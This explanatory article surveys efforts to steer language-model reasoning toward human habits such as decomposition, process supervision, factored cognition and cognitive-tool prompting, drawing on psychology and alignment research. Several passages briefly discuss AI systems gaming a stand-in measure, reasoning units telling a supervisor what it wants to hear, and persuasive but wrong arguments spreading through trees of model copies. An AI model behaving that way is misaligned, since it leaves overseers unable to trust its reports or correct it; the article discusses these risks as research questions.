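# Steering language-model reasoning toward human problem-solving habits such as decomposition

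## What a human problem-solving prior is and where it can enter a language model

Steering a language model toward human problem-solving habits means getting it to work through hard problems as people typically do, by splitting a problem into parts, setting subgoals, checking steps, and revising a plan that has stopped working. Researchers have tried many methods, from placing a few sentences of advice before the question to directly changing the numbers the model computes as it runs. They mainly want more reliable answers, but some also hope that a model working in small, familiar steps will be easier to trust.

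A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next fragment of text (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. It appends one of the probable fragments and repeats the calculation to build an answer. The calculation depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. The trace is part of the computation, because the model performs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per fragment and each fragment feeds into later calculations. A longer trace therefore gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write long traces before answering.

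Two kinds of further training matter here. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, a model learns to reproduce example solutions, such as worked exercises, which show it a method for solving the problem. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model tries problems by any method and earns a reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct, for instance by comparing a number with the known result. Training then makes the kind of text that led to rewarded answers more probable.

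In statistics, a prior is what one assumes before seeing the evidence. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (Kryven, Wyeth and colleagues, 2025) uses "human priors" in a related sense, mainly for people's expectation that the world has regular structure. In the study, 30 people searched mazes with repeating units for a hidden exit. They tended to search unit by unit, even where the shortest search on average would have cut across the units. A human cognitive prior is a built-in preference of this sort for solving problems in ways people typically do. It saves effort on problems it suits but is a disadvantage on others.

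### How people break problems down

The classic account comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who from the mid-1950s wrote computer programs meant to solve problems by the same steps as people. *Human Problem Solving*, a survey of their theory as it stood in 1970, describes a solver as moving through a "problem space", in which each point is a state of knowledge and each move applies an operation. The space is usually far too large to search in full, so the solver needs hints about where to go next. One common source of hints is means-ends analysis, in which the solver compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference, finds an operation that reduces it, and applies that operation. For example, someone who wants a shelf on the wall notices that the shelf is on the floor, thinks of screws, sees that screws need holes, and makes drilling the holes a subgoal.

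Their best-known example is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the remaining nine digits, but many people finish in ten minutes or less because they start with the most constrained column. Five plus five is ten, so T is 0 and a 1 carries over, which narrows the next choice. Each column is a small problem whose result the solver can write down and stop thinking about.

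In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician Polya turned similar observations into advice. His list has four phases: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out while checking each step, and look back at the result. His suggestions for planning include solving part of the problem first, and keeping only part of the condition to see how far that determines the unknown. Looking back includes trying to derive the result in a different way. Many of the instructions researchers now write for language models would fit on this list.

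Neither account settles which parts to choose. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposed that people pick subgoals by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the mental cost of making it. Their example is a walk from work to the post office. The direct route may be shortest, but if you know the way to your usual café, and the way on from there is easy to work out, planning via the café saves thought at the price of a few extra steps. In their model, the value of heading from a place *s* to a subgoal *z* is

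R(s, z) = expected value of [−(length of the path) − (time spent planning it)].

The value of a set of subgoals is then the best total a planner can achieve by chaining them, averaged over all the trips it may have to make.

The formula implies that a subgoal's value depends on how the planner searches, which matters for machines. In a small grid, a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the search effort of two systematic search methods but increased that of a random walk, which would often have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint.

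Correa and colleagues tested the idea on 806 people, each of whom learned to move around one of 30 small maps and then named places they would use as subgoals. Among the theories that derive subgoals from some purpose they serve, the one based on how much computation planning takes fitted the choices best. A simple rule of thumb, choosing the place that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between other places, fitted even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like this rule as a less demanding substitute for the full calculation. The subgoals people named were only weakly linked to the routes they took. Where several shortest routes existed, people's own routes were consistent with the subgoals they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes.

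Some problems are easier to solve by finding a different representation than by decomposing them. Simon and Newell describe a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants and ask how few matches it needs. One can split the tournament into rounds and add up the matches, or notice that every match eliminates exactly one player, so the answer is 108. Their theory explained little about how people find such a representation, and they had tested it in detail only on chess, logic proofs and letter arithmetic. These are well-structured problems, with clear goals and known methods. Ill-structured problems, with unclear goals and several defensible answers, are harder to decompose because it isn't obvious what would count as a finished part.

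### Which human limits these habits answer

Simon and Newell traced human problem-solving habits to a few properties of the mind. It works on essentially one thing at a time, its short-term memory holds about seven symbols, and moving a symbol into long-term memory takes five to ten seconds. They remarked that a system without these properties might solve problems quite differently.

Chess players follow one line of moves until they can judge the position, then return to the starting point and try another. A program can instead keep a list of every promising position and always continue from the best one. A checkmate-finding program that worked this way appeared considerably more efficient, but a person would have to spend a lot of time memorising the list. Following one line at a time is a second-best method that suits people's limited memory.

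Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea experimentally in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*. Their participants watched a ball enter an H-shaped maze and vanish. Three clicks marked when it entered, turned into a side arm and stopped, and participants had to infer from the timing which of four exits it had reached. The best strategy is to compare both time intervals with all four paths at once, which the senior author, Mehrdad Jazayeri, likens to having four conversations at a time (MIT, *How the brain solves complicated problems*, 2025). Participants instead split the task, choosing left or right from the first interval and then up or down from the second. They sometimes revised the first choice when the second interval fitted neither arm on that side. Splitting the task made them less accurate, because the second interval also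 carries information about the first turn.

The researchers then trained small neural networks on the maze. Networks without imposed limits adopted the optimal strategy. Limiting parallel processing pushed the networks toward splitting the task in two, but only networks with all the limits inferred from the human data behaved like people. At least for this task, networks with more capacity did not need the human habit. More generally, *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) attributes the character of human intelligence to limited time, computation and communication, constraints that AI systems need not share.

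A human-looking preference can, however, come from practice on good solutions, without any human-style shortage of memory. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict shortest paths on maps that included the 30 from the earlier human study. The training data did not label subgoals and showed all equally short paths equally often, yet the networks learned to favour paths through the places that people pick as subgoals. Networks trained on random walks did not. The effect was small, though, and did not extend to explicit planning. A second type of network, which could fill in a path in any order, did not start with the places people would name.

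Language models fall between these cases. They can keep many pages of text available at once, so they seem not to need habits that exist to spare a seven-symbol memory. But they write one fragment at a time and make mistakes along the way, so habits that help people under those conditions may well help models too. Models also learn from human writing, so they may already have these habits in some form. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, examined 192,000 traces from 18 models and found nearly every element of human reasoning they looked for, including decomposition and backtracking. The models differed from people mainly in metacognitive control, which means monitoring and directing one's own reasoning, for example by choosing a strategy or judging progress. Most often, they began building a solution before setting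 out what the problem was. If that is right, steering should focus more on when models decompose a problem than on whether they can.

### The two watchmakers

One argument for decomposition assumes only that work sometimes goes wrong, and nothing about human memory. Simon (1962) makes it in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of about 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. Each of Hora's watches takes 111 small assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), and an interruption destroys only the one in progress.

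If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus finishes a watch uninterrupted with probability 0.99^1000, which Simon gave as 44 in a million. Hora finishes a ten-part assembly uninterrupted with probability 0.99^10, or about 90% of the time. Simon concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

That last figure is wrong, as Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, explains to students of computer systems at MIT. Simon had multiplied in the work lost per interruption where the calculation needs the work lost per assembly. The correct method starts from the expected number of tries to add one part, T = 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance of interruption. Since every failure means rebuilding what came before, the expected number of steps for k parts is

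S(k) = T + T·S(k − 1), which gives S(k) = T(T^k − 1)/(T − 1).

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each small assembly and 1,174 for all 111. Tempus needs 1,973 times as many steps as Hora, about half the ratio Simon gave.

Simon applied the parable directly to thought, with partial results that the solver can recognise as progress playing the role of stable subassemblies. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about fifty billion billion tries on average to open by blind search. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Without the clicks, having ten separate dials would not shorten the search, so the argument depends on the solver being able to recognise progress.

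The same holds for errors in reasoning, though here the parable somewhat overstates the benefit of decomposition. Tempus always knows when a watch has fallen apart, but a wrong step in an argument can look right. If each of 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of a silent error, the probability that all are right is 0.99^1000, whether or not they are grouped into tens. Grouping helps only when something detects a faulty group and the solver redoes that group alone.

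The example's main assumption is that the parts are nearly independent. Hora can finish one group of ten without knowing the state of the others, and joining a sound group to the rest does not damage it. Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable". Over short periods each part behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends on them only in an aggregate way. For example, in a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them, each room settles to its own temperature within hours, but the whole building evens out only over days. Simon conceded that very few of all conceivable systems have this property, though he thought it common in nature.

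Hora also starts out knowing where to divide the watch. Finding the correct division among thousands of plausible wrong ones can be very hard, and Saltzer lists this among the arguments against hierarchy that Simon left out. A division may also need extra components, or prevent the whole from doing something it has to do.

### Where the structure can go

An everyday question illustrates both where a human problem-solving prior could enter a language model and the trouble with near-independence. Someone has to collect a parcel from the post office and then catch a train at 14:10. The post office is ten minutes' walk from home, has a fifteen-minute queue, and closes from 13:00 to 14:00. The station is twenty-five minutes from the post office. What is the latest time they can leave home?

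The right answer is to leave at 12:35, which gives the traveller just enough time to get through the post office queue by 13:00. The stages add up to fifty minutes, which suggests leaving at 13:20, but the traveller would then reach the post office at 13:30, find it shut, and have to wait until it reopened, arriving at the station at 14:40. The length of the trip and the opening hours look like separate subproblems, but solving them separately causes the mistake, because waiting for the post office to reopen makes the trip longer.

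The easiest place to intervene is the instruction. Reasoning guidance is text placed before a problem that specifies which reasoning steps the model should take and in what order. Here, the guidance might be to list every fixed time, work backwards from the train, and then compare each stage with the list. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the model might not follow the guidance.

A second option is to divide the work into separate calls, where each call is one run of the model on one piece of text. An ordinary program could have one call extract the fixed times, another add up the stages, and a third combine the results. Factored cognition takes this approach furthest, splitting a large reasoning task into many small, mostly independent tasks that can each be solved with little context. The outside program guarantees that the work is divided, but a call that receives only the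 walking and queuing times will return fifty minutes, because it has no information about the lunch break. A correct final answer then depends on the call that combines the results.

Developers can also add a check on each step. For example, a second model or a few lines of code can compare "arrive at the post office at 13:30" with the opening hours, reject the step, and send the first model back to redo it. Like the click in the safe example, this check gives feedback on a single step. Process supervision means judging or rewarding the steps of a solution, not only its final result.

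The remaining routes use training to change the model's weights, so the habit should appear without a prompt. Developers can collect worked solutions to many such errands, in which the writer sets out the constraints before doing any arithmetic, and fine-tune the model to reproduce them. They can also train the model with a reward. If they reward only the correct answer, 12:35, decomposition spreads only if it leads to correct answers more often than the alternatives. They can instead reward the human habit directly, by giving extra credit for solving a subproblem or catching an error.

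The last place a prior can enter is the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on its way to each new fragment of text. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs to change its behaviour. If researchers find a pattern in them that accompanies going back to check, they can strengthen it just as the trace reaches 13:20. This requires access to the model's internals, and researchers first have to establish that the pattern produces checking and not just the words that usually go with it.

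## The case for decomposition as a route to trustworthy models

The main argument for decomposition as a safety measure starts from tasks whose answers people can't check, or can't check in time. Anyone can check the answer to the parcel errand against a clock, but many of the tasks people most want a machine's help with are harder to verify. For example, nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a model was right about a vaccine's long-term effects.

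### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the argument in 2022 for Ought, a nonprofit working on machine learning as an aid to reasoning. They place systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers supervise outcomes, adjusting the whole system until its final results score well, however it gets them. At the other, developers supervise the process, building the system from steps that people understand and training each step on whether it was the right thing to do at that point.

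Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. In Ought's sketch, the system clarifies the question, then searches for studies. It checks whether each study's participants resemble the user, whether it was a randomised trial, and whether the risk of bias is tolerable. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, it relaxes the question and searches again. A researcher who doesn't know whether this user should take iron can still show a model how to recognise a randomised trial, and can grade its attempts. Training on outcomes would mean rewarding the answers users liked, or waiting to find out which users felt better.

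Written as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. For many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy, results come too late or cost too much for anyone to train a system on them. (Empirical.)
2. Where developers can measure results, they measure a stand-in for what they want, and a capable enough system will find ways to score well on the stand-in without doing the job. (Empirical, as a prediction about future systems.)
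3. People can demonstrate a short step, and judge someone else's attempt at it, without knowing how the whole task will turn out. (Empirical.)
4. People or models can split long tasks into short steps that make sense on their own. (Empirical.)
5. If every step is sound and the steps fit together, the result deserves trust even when nobody can check it directly. (Partly conceptual. It holds by definition for a valid proof, but elsewhere it depends on how small errors add up, which is empirical.)
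6. Systems built this way can work well enough that developers will choose them and keep them that way. (Empirical.)

The conclusion is that developers should learn to supervise process now, so that less rests on optimising a result nobody can judge.

Ought calls splitting long tasks the fundamental problem to solve. Its introduction for programmers, *Factored Cognition*, describes this splitting as a prerequisite for making a language model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise.

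The case for trusting a result because of the steps that produced it rests on examples from engineering and science. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Archaeologists trust a date for the oldest stone tools because they can date the surrounding sediment from magnetic traces in its minerals. These are good examples, but in both cases people had already tested the parts against results many times, whereas a step such as "judge whether this study is biased" has a much weaker record.

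Process supervision leaves some computation opaque. Ought concedes that any neural network is outcome-based to some extent, because training sets its weights to whatever makes the whole network perform well. Decomposition makes the opaque pieces smaller and gives each one a task that a person can describe and test.

Keeping a system's parts separate may be harder than building them. Ought admits that training a system end to end will almost always improve any single measure of performance, and that the parts may then no longer do what their names suggest. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi without human examples, has a component that looks like a model of the world. Because all its components were trained together to maximise the final reward, that component need not represent anything a person would recognise. Ought hoped that one part of a process-based system could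 review proposed changes and reject any that blurred the other parts' roles. A commenter on Ought's post asked why the people maintaining such a system would add that safeguard while under pressure to improve results. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to survive because they are cheaper, as when one general vision network serves many different robots.

In 2022, Ought judged that process-based systems were ahead, mainly because most software contained little machine learning. Reasoning models have since shifted toward outcome supervision through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This method's successes are in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. They show that outcome supervision is hard to beat in those areas, but are much weaker evidence about thirty-year forecasts.

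### Reasoning that people can predict

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many people want AI that reasons as they would if they had enough time and information, and that truthfully reports its reasoning. To rely on a system sensibly, users need to anticipate where it will fail, which requires understanding its reasons. People tend to interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own, so familiar reasoning should be easier to understand and correct.

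Keswani and colleagues say that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning is easier to understand. They cite indirect evidence, including a study by Chanda and colleagues (2024) of an AI that explains suspected melanomas much as dermatologists do. Dermatologists trusted the AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own.

They also surveyed 150 people in the United States, excluding eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three hypothetical systems. The first could not explain how it reached its decisions. The second explained itself accurately but reasoned in ways that could feel foreign. The third explained itself accurately and mirrored how "a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem". When asked to assume that all three were equally accurate, 86.6% could imagine situations in which they would prefer the one that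 reasoned like a person.

The preference depended heavily on the task. Across 16 uses, a statistically significant majority chose human reasoning in only five, including advising on moral dilemmas, deciding bail, allocating scarce medical resources and choosing military targets. Participants leaned toward machine reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging card fraud. For forecasting weather and scheduling meetings, they leaned toward the system that gave no explanation. Roughly speaking, people cared least about the reasoning when they would soon find out whether the answer was right, which fits Ought's reason for looking at process.

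Participants also ranked six systems for two life-and-death uses, allocating donor kidneys and deciding what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. Their first choice was an easily understood system that reasoned like a human and that they could modify. Their second was the same system without the ability to modify it, and their third was an easily understood, modifiable system that reasoned like a machine. So they seem to have valued human-like reasoning for more than ease of understanding, and to have valued it more than the ability to modify the system.

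It is less clear what this means for real models, because the survey assumed equal accuracy and truthful explanations, the two things a user of a real system most needs to establish. The wording also made the human-reasoning option more appealing, since few people would turn down a thoughtful, informed adviser. On a scale from 0 to 5, the effect of similarity on trust was 0.37 points higher in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones, the smallest rise of the five qualities measured. The rise was 0.80 for clear explanations and 0.76 for correcting participants' own likely biases.

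A system cannot correct someone's biases if it reasons exactly as they do. If a doctor and an AI share a blind spot, their agreement will reassure the doctor without making the diagnosis any safer. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a different approach can catch errors people miss. They argue only that some people and organisations may be unwilling to delegate serious decisions to an AI that doesn't reason like a human, not that human-like reasoning is always best. That's plausible, but it concerns adoption, and the survey did not test whether people are better at predicting the mistakes of a system that reasons as they do.

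A model can also lay out its steps and still reason in a way its users find unfamiliar. Keswani and colleagues point to models of moral choice that score each option by adding up weighted features. Anyone can read the weights, but when researchers interviewed people about allocating kidneys, many described rules with cut-offs, which a weighted sum cannot express.

### Systems that generalise as people do

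Checking steps helps with reasoning that somebody has examined. People also want to know what a system will do in situations nobody has checked, which depends on its inductive biases, the assumptions a learner uses to generalize from the examples it has seen to new cases. Many rules fit any set of examples, so a model trained on a thousand careful answers to medical questions may have learned to be careful, or only to sound like a doctor. Most people would expect it to have learned to be careful, because they would conclude that about a human trainee.

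*AI alignment as a translation problem* concludes that developers should give AI systems human inductive biases. It rejects the alternative of building systems with fewer of these biases and hoping for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained by a weaker supervisor learns what the supervisor meant despite the supervisor's mistakes. The post therefore favours research on brain-like AI, though it considers this a long shot.

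In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed an approach called cognitive emulation. They wanted systems that solve problems through the kinds of steps a person might take, with as little unexplained computation as possible in between. Such a system would copy human reasoning, not the workings of brain cells. The proposal aims to limit what a system can do more than to give it good intentions. If a system's abilities come only from steps that people understand, people who know what those steps can achieve also know roughly what the system can't do.

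Human limits can reduce a model's accuracy. In the H-shaped maze, networks without these limits found a more accurate strategy than people did. A company that accepted such limits in its models would have to compete with companies that did not.

There is also little evidence that human-like behaviour on one task carries over to another. For example, the human-like preference that Li and McClelland found in their path-predicting networks did not extend to explicit planning. Language models often sound like people, but they know far more than any one person, and users can prompt them to behave in very unhuman ways. Human-like behaviour in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do elsewhere.

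### What happened when people worked in small pieces

Researchers can use people instead of AI to test whether long tasks can be split into short, self-contained steps. They can give each person only a little time or context and see whether the group still gets the answer.

The time-limited version ran from September to November 2018. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require code. One problem is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had not seen the problem. Ought (2018) described the project as a way to see which strategies people come up with when the software does not force them into a tree of questions and answers.

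The players spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. That averages 72 minutes per problem started, within the 20 to 90 minutes that the organisers expected one player working alone to need. But the organisers had no solo group for comparison, and only 25 problems passed through more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient than working alone when the players are inexperienced, as these were.

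The longest chain, of 41 players, ended with a one-line bug still in its program, because ten minutes was too short to find a mistake in a program that size. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a task that needed no knowledge of the whole, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug, however, often required understanding both the problem and the code. The group could write new pieces in ten-minute turns, but it struggled to find out which existing piece was wrong, and decomposition depends on finding the faulty piece to contain errors.

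Ought (2020) tested the other restriction, on context, by asking people to judge arguments they could see only in part. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and defended the claim in both cases with a small tree of subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

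The main analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the group accepted.

| What the judges evaluated | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim with quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

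Accuracy rises down the table, but the evidence is weak. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate, and the results don't show whether the last two rows really differ. After seeing the data, the researchers chose how to combine the judgments and how strict to be, separately for each row. For the full trees, the best result in effect required even the most sceptical judge of each step to give it a better than 23% chance. Two other reasonable settings reduced accuracy to 0.59 and 0.55. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought itself calls the method brittle.

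One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Someone who read the whole review would learn that one of them had finished college, but the clues were spread across about 5,000 characters of text, and no 200-character quotation could correct the impression. Using a typical setting, the researchers examined nine false claims that the group had accepted. In eight, judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing.

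This counts against the idea that people can judge a short step well without seeing the rest. A judge can tell whether a quotation supports a claim, but has trouble telling whether something outside the quotation overturns the claim, as with the post office's lunch break. Ought suggested larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the rebutter's own words, but had not yet tried any of them. Showing every judge the whole review would solve the problem, but then each judge would be doing the whole task.

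### Whether finding the division is the hard part

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought anyone who had worked in a company should have expected the relay result. In a deliberately one-sided critique in 2022, he argued that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work, and that the hard part is finding the right division, including what information each piece needs about the others. He accepted that some problems divide well, and gave production lines and competitive markets as examples. But a safety strategy based on decomposition requires dividing nearly every problem, and then its subproblems. One piece that nobody can divide without losing something essential can ruin the result.

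Wentworth gave the example of writing a contract. A business owner knows what the contract is for, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth would expect an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two of them together, even though people have had centuries, and plenty of financial incentive, to make such partnerships work. An engineer who shared his doubts described projects where the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, which only someone who understood both could see. Teams of ten coped by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped, which is the opposite of working with little context.

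The simplest reply was that large companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth answered that a hundred people also put in a hundred times the hours. The test is whether a group can succeed when no single person does a large part of the thinking, and large companies do not work like that.

Other replies pointed to differences between a company and a set of model calls. Much economic theory attributes the inefficiency of organisations to people having different goals, and copies of one model might all have the same goals. Wentworth thought conveying information was at least as much of a problem as conflict, and a commenter gave an example. During the pandemic, housemates who trusted each other had spent hours a week negotiating rules about risk. They saved most of that time by charging themselves a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Their interests hadn't changed,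 but they could now see from the price how much a walk or a takeaway meal cost the others.

Wentworth did accept another difference, which is that a company has to train each of its hundred employees in an elaborate way of working, while a developer who has worked out a protocol for one model can use it in every call. He thought that if this was what made decomposition viable, its supporters should put it at the centre of their proposals and test it on people first. Relay did not test it, because the players had no worked-out protocol and little practice. One of Wentworth's critics had predicted that the relay would struggle, because explaining a hard problem takes longer than ten minutes, but remained hopeful about AI systems.

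On balance, the human experiments show that decomposition works badly without a good plan for it, which is a weaker conclusion than Wentworth draws. Some of the players' difficulties should shrink for language models, which can read a ten-page document in seconds. The trouble with the film reviews is more likely to carry over, because a model that receives two misleading quotations can't see the missing context any more than a person can. Experiments that split problems across model calls can test this directly.

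### Human-like reasoning and good aims

Even perfect decomposition into human-like steps would leave open what the system is trying to do. Copying human thought would also copy human failings. People lie, steal and start wars, and a psychopath can plan a crime by setting subgoals and checking each step. In the discussion of the relay experiment by Goldhaber and Evans, one commenter argued that most people, given enormous power, would probably destroy themselves by accident, so even a well-meaning person isn't safe to scale up.

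The best reply came from another commenter in the same discussion, who argued that the basic unit only has to be inexpensive and honest, not good. Honest here means that a unit puts all its effort into answering the question it is asked, and that units exchange messages only in plain English that an operator can read. The commenter compared this to a bureaucracy in which everybody simply does their job, so an inspector can learn what is going on by following the official paperwork. On this view, human-like steps make the system inspectable, and good aims have to come from the people who decide what to ask it.

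That claim is more defensible, but the difficulty is now making the units honest, which training doesn't do by default. Real departments, to which the commenter compares these units, have reasons to make themselves look good and to tell the boss what the boss wants to hear. A model rewarded for pleasing its supervisor is in a similar position.

Wentworth added a problem that remains even if every unit means well. He was discussing a scheme associated with the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a person with little time passes subquestions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. In a very large tree of copies, one will send back an argument that is persuasive but wrong. Each copy above it has little time and passes on whatever seems most convincing, so the arguments that reach the top are the ones most likely to be passed on, which may not be the true ones. One reply suggested more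 frequent checks against facts, which would help, but Ought's case began with tasks for which such checks are scarce.

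## Instructing a model to follow the structure of human reasoning

Zhou and colleagues introduced least-to-most prompting, an early form of reasoning guidance, in 2022 to help models solve problems harder than the worked examples in their prompts. The model breaks a problem into simpler subproblems, then solves them in order. For the parcel errand, it might work out when the traveller must leave the post office to catch the train, then when the post office is open, and finally when to leave home.

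### From fixed lists to cognitive tools

Later prompts specified other steps besides decomposition. Kramer and Baumann's "cognitive prompting" (2024) takes a model through eight steps in a fixed order, from restating the problem and listing the given information to checking the solution. A person, by contrast, would skip some of these steps on an easy problem and repeat others on a hard one.

Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, left the order to the model. They gave it four "cognitive tools", each of which is a further call to the same model with a specialised prompt:

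- *Understand question* identifies the concepts involved and any theorems that might help, without solving the problem.
- *Recall related* supplies two or three similar problems with worked solutions.
- *Examine answer* looks for miscalculations, wrong assumptions and forgotten constraints in the reasoning so far.
- *Backtracking* finds the first faulty step and proposes another route from the last sound one.

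When the model writes a tool call, a program pauses the model, runs the tool on a limited part of the text, and inserts the result. The model can use the tools in any order or ignore them. The prompt recommends them for complex or ambiguous questions and promises $1,000,000 for a correct solution.

Ebouky and colleagues tested the tools on three sets of competition-style mathematics problems, using models that had not been specially trained as reasoning models. The table shows pass@1, the percentage chance that a single attempt is correct, without and with the tools.

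| Model | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) | AMC (83 problems) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5 → 14.6 | 71.7 → 73.7 | 43.9 → 47.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2 → 32.1 | 74.1 → 81.8 | 52.6 → 62.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 → 8.8 | 43.2 → 50.7 | 20.3 → 28.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 → 29.8 | 57.0 → 74.7 | 33.0 → 51.0 | 17.4 |

Within each family, the larger model gained more. On AIME, a test of 30 problems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 8 correct answers (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%), close to the 44.6% of o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

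The tools also did better than the fixed list of eight steps. On another set of 50 mathematics problems, the list raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 52.8% to 66.0% but slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest models. The tools improved the scores of all four models and raised Llama 3.3 70B's to 80.0%.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the human habits. Each tool alone raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 52.8% to between 74.9% and 79.5%. Such similar gains from different tools suggest that something they share accounts for much of the effect. One candidate is the ability to write and run Python programs, which the model with tools also had. The baseline model received only the question and the words "Solve the math problem".

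A worked example from Ebouky and colleagues shows why this matters. Llama 3.1 8B has to find the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491. Without tools, it makes a division error and answers 3. With tools, it first calls *understand question*, which outputs a suggestion to factorise each number. The model doesn't follow the suggestion. It gets the correct answer, 21, by running a short program, and *examine answer* then accepts the result. The study lacks two baselines needed for a fair test of the tools, one with code alone and another with the same amount of extra computation.

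### What people and models do when they reason

Ebouky and colleagues chose their four habits by hand, whereas Li and colleagues tried to learn from data which habits go with success on which problems, and to base instructions on the results. Their study is the most thorough attempt so far to connect the psychology of problem solving with prompting. The November 2026 version differs in important ways from the first, published a year earlier.

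They describe reasoning with a vocabulary of 28 elements. Four are properties that valid reasoning keeps throughout, such as logical coherence. A plan for the parcel errand lacks coherence if the traveller collects the parcel at 13:30 from a post office that is shut then. Five are metacognitive controls, including self-awareness (noticing that one doesn't know the opening hours) and goal management (setting and adjusting subgoals). Seven are ways of organising knowledge, such as by time (a schedule) or by cause and effect (a long queue makes the traveller miss the train).

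The remaining twelve are operations. Selective attention picks out the lunch break as the detail that matters. Decomposition splits the trip into stages and combines the results. Forward chaining adds up times from leaving home, while backward chaining works back from the train. Li and colleagues also distinguish verification, which checks a single step (is the post office open at 13:30?), from evaluation, which assesses whether the whole approach is making progress.

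Besides the 192,000 model traces, the study includes a direct comparison with people. The researchers wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise: ten story problems that require a calculation, ten problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten case analyses with several parties and no single right answer. They recruited 240 people online to think aloud while solving some of the problems, which produced 1,346 usable transcripts. Fifteen models each wrote one trace for every problem.

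A language model then marked where each element occurred in a trace, using prompts that the researchers had refined against human judgments. Each element received a score *s* of 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Since longer traces contain more of everything, the researchers adjusted the score for a trace of *w* words to

s′ = s × log(368) / log(w),

where 368 words is the median length. An element that is clearly present in a trace ten times as long therefore counts as 1.44 instead of 2.

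An example from the first version of the study shows one typical difference. The task was to decide whether dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. One participant remembered that the two corners have the same colour, saw that every domino covers one black and one white square, and concluded that it can't be done. The explanation took 166 tokens (text fragments). DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote 7,632. It started by labelling squares one at a time and got the colours along the diagonal wrong. As with the tennis tournament in Simon and Newell's work, the problem is easy once the solver finds the right way to represent it.

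Models often skip that search. Forward chaining was the most common first element in their traces, starting 36% of those on algorithmic problems, which have a fixed method, and 45% of those on diagnosis problems. The sequence most strongly associated with success began with selective attention. The researchers point out that human experts also work out what kind of problem they have before they try to solve it.

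Models also check themselves less when a problem has no clear answer, while people keep checking. The table shows how the adjusted scores changed between story problems and case analyses.

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
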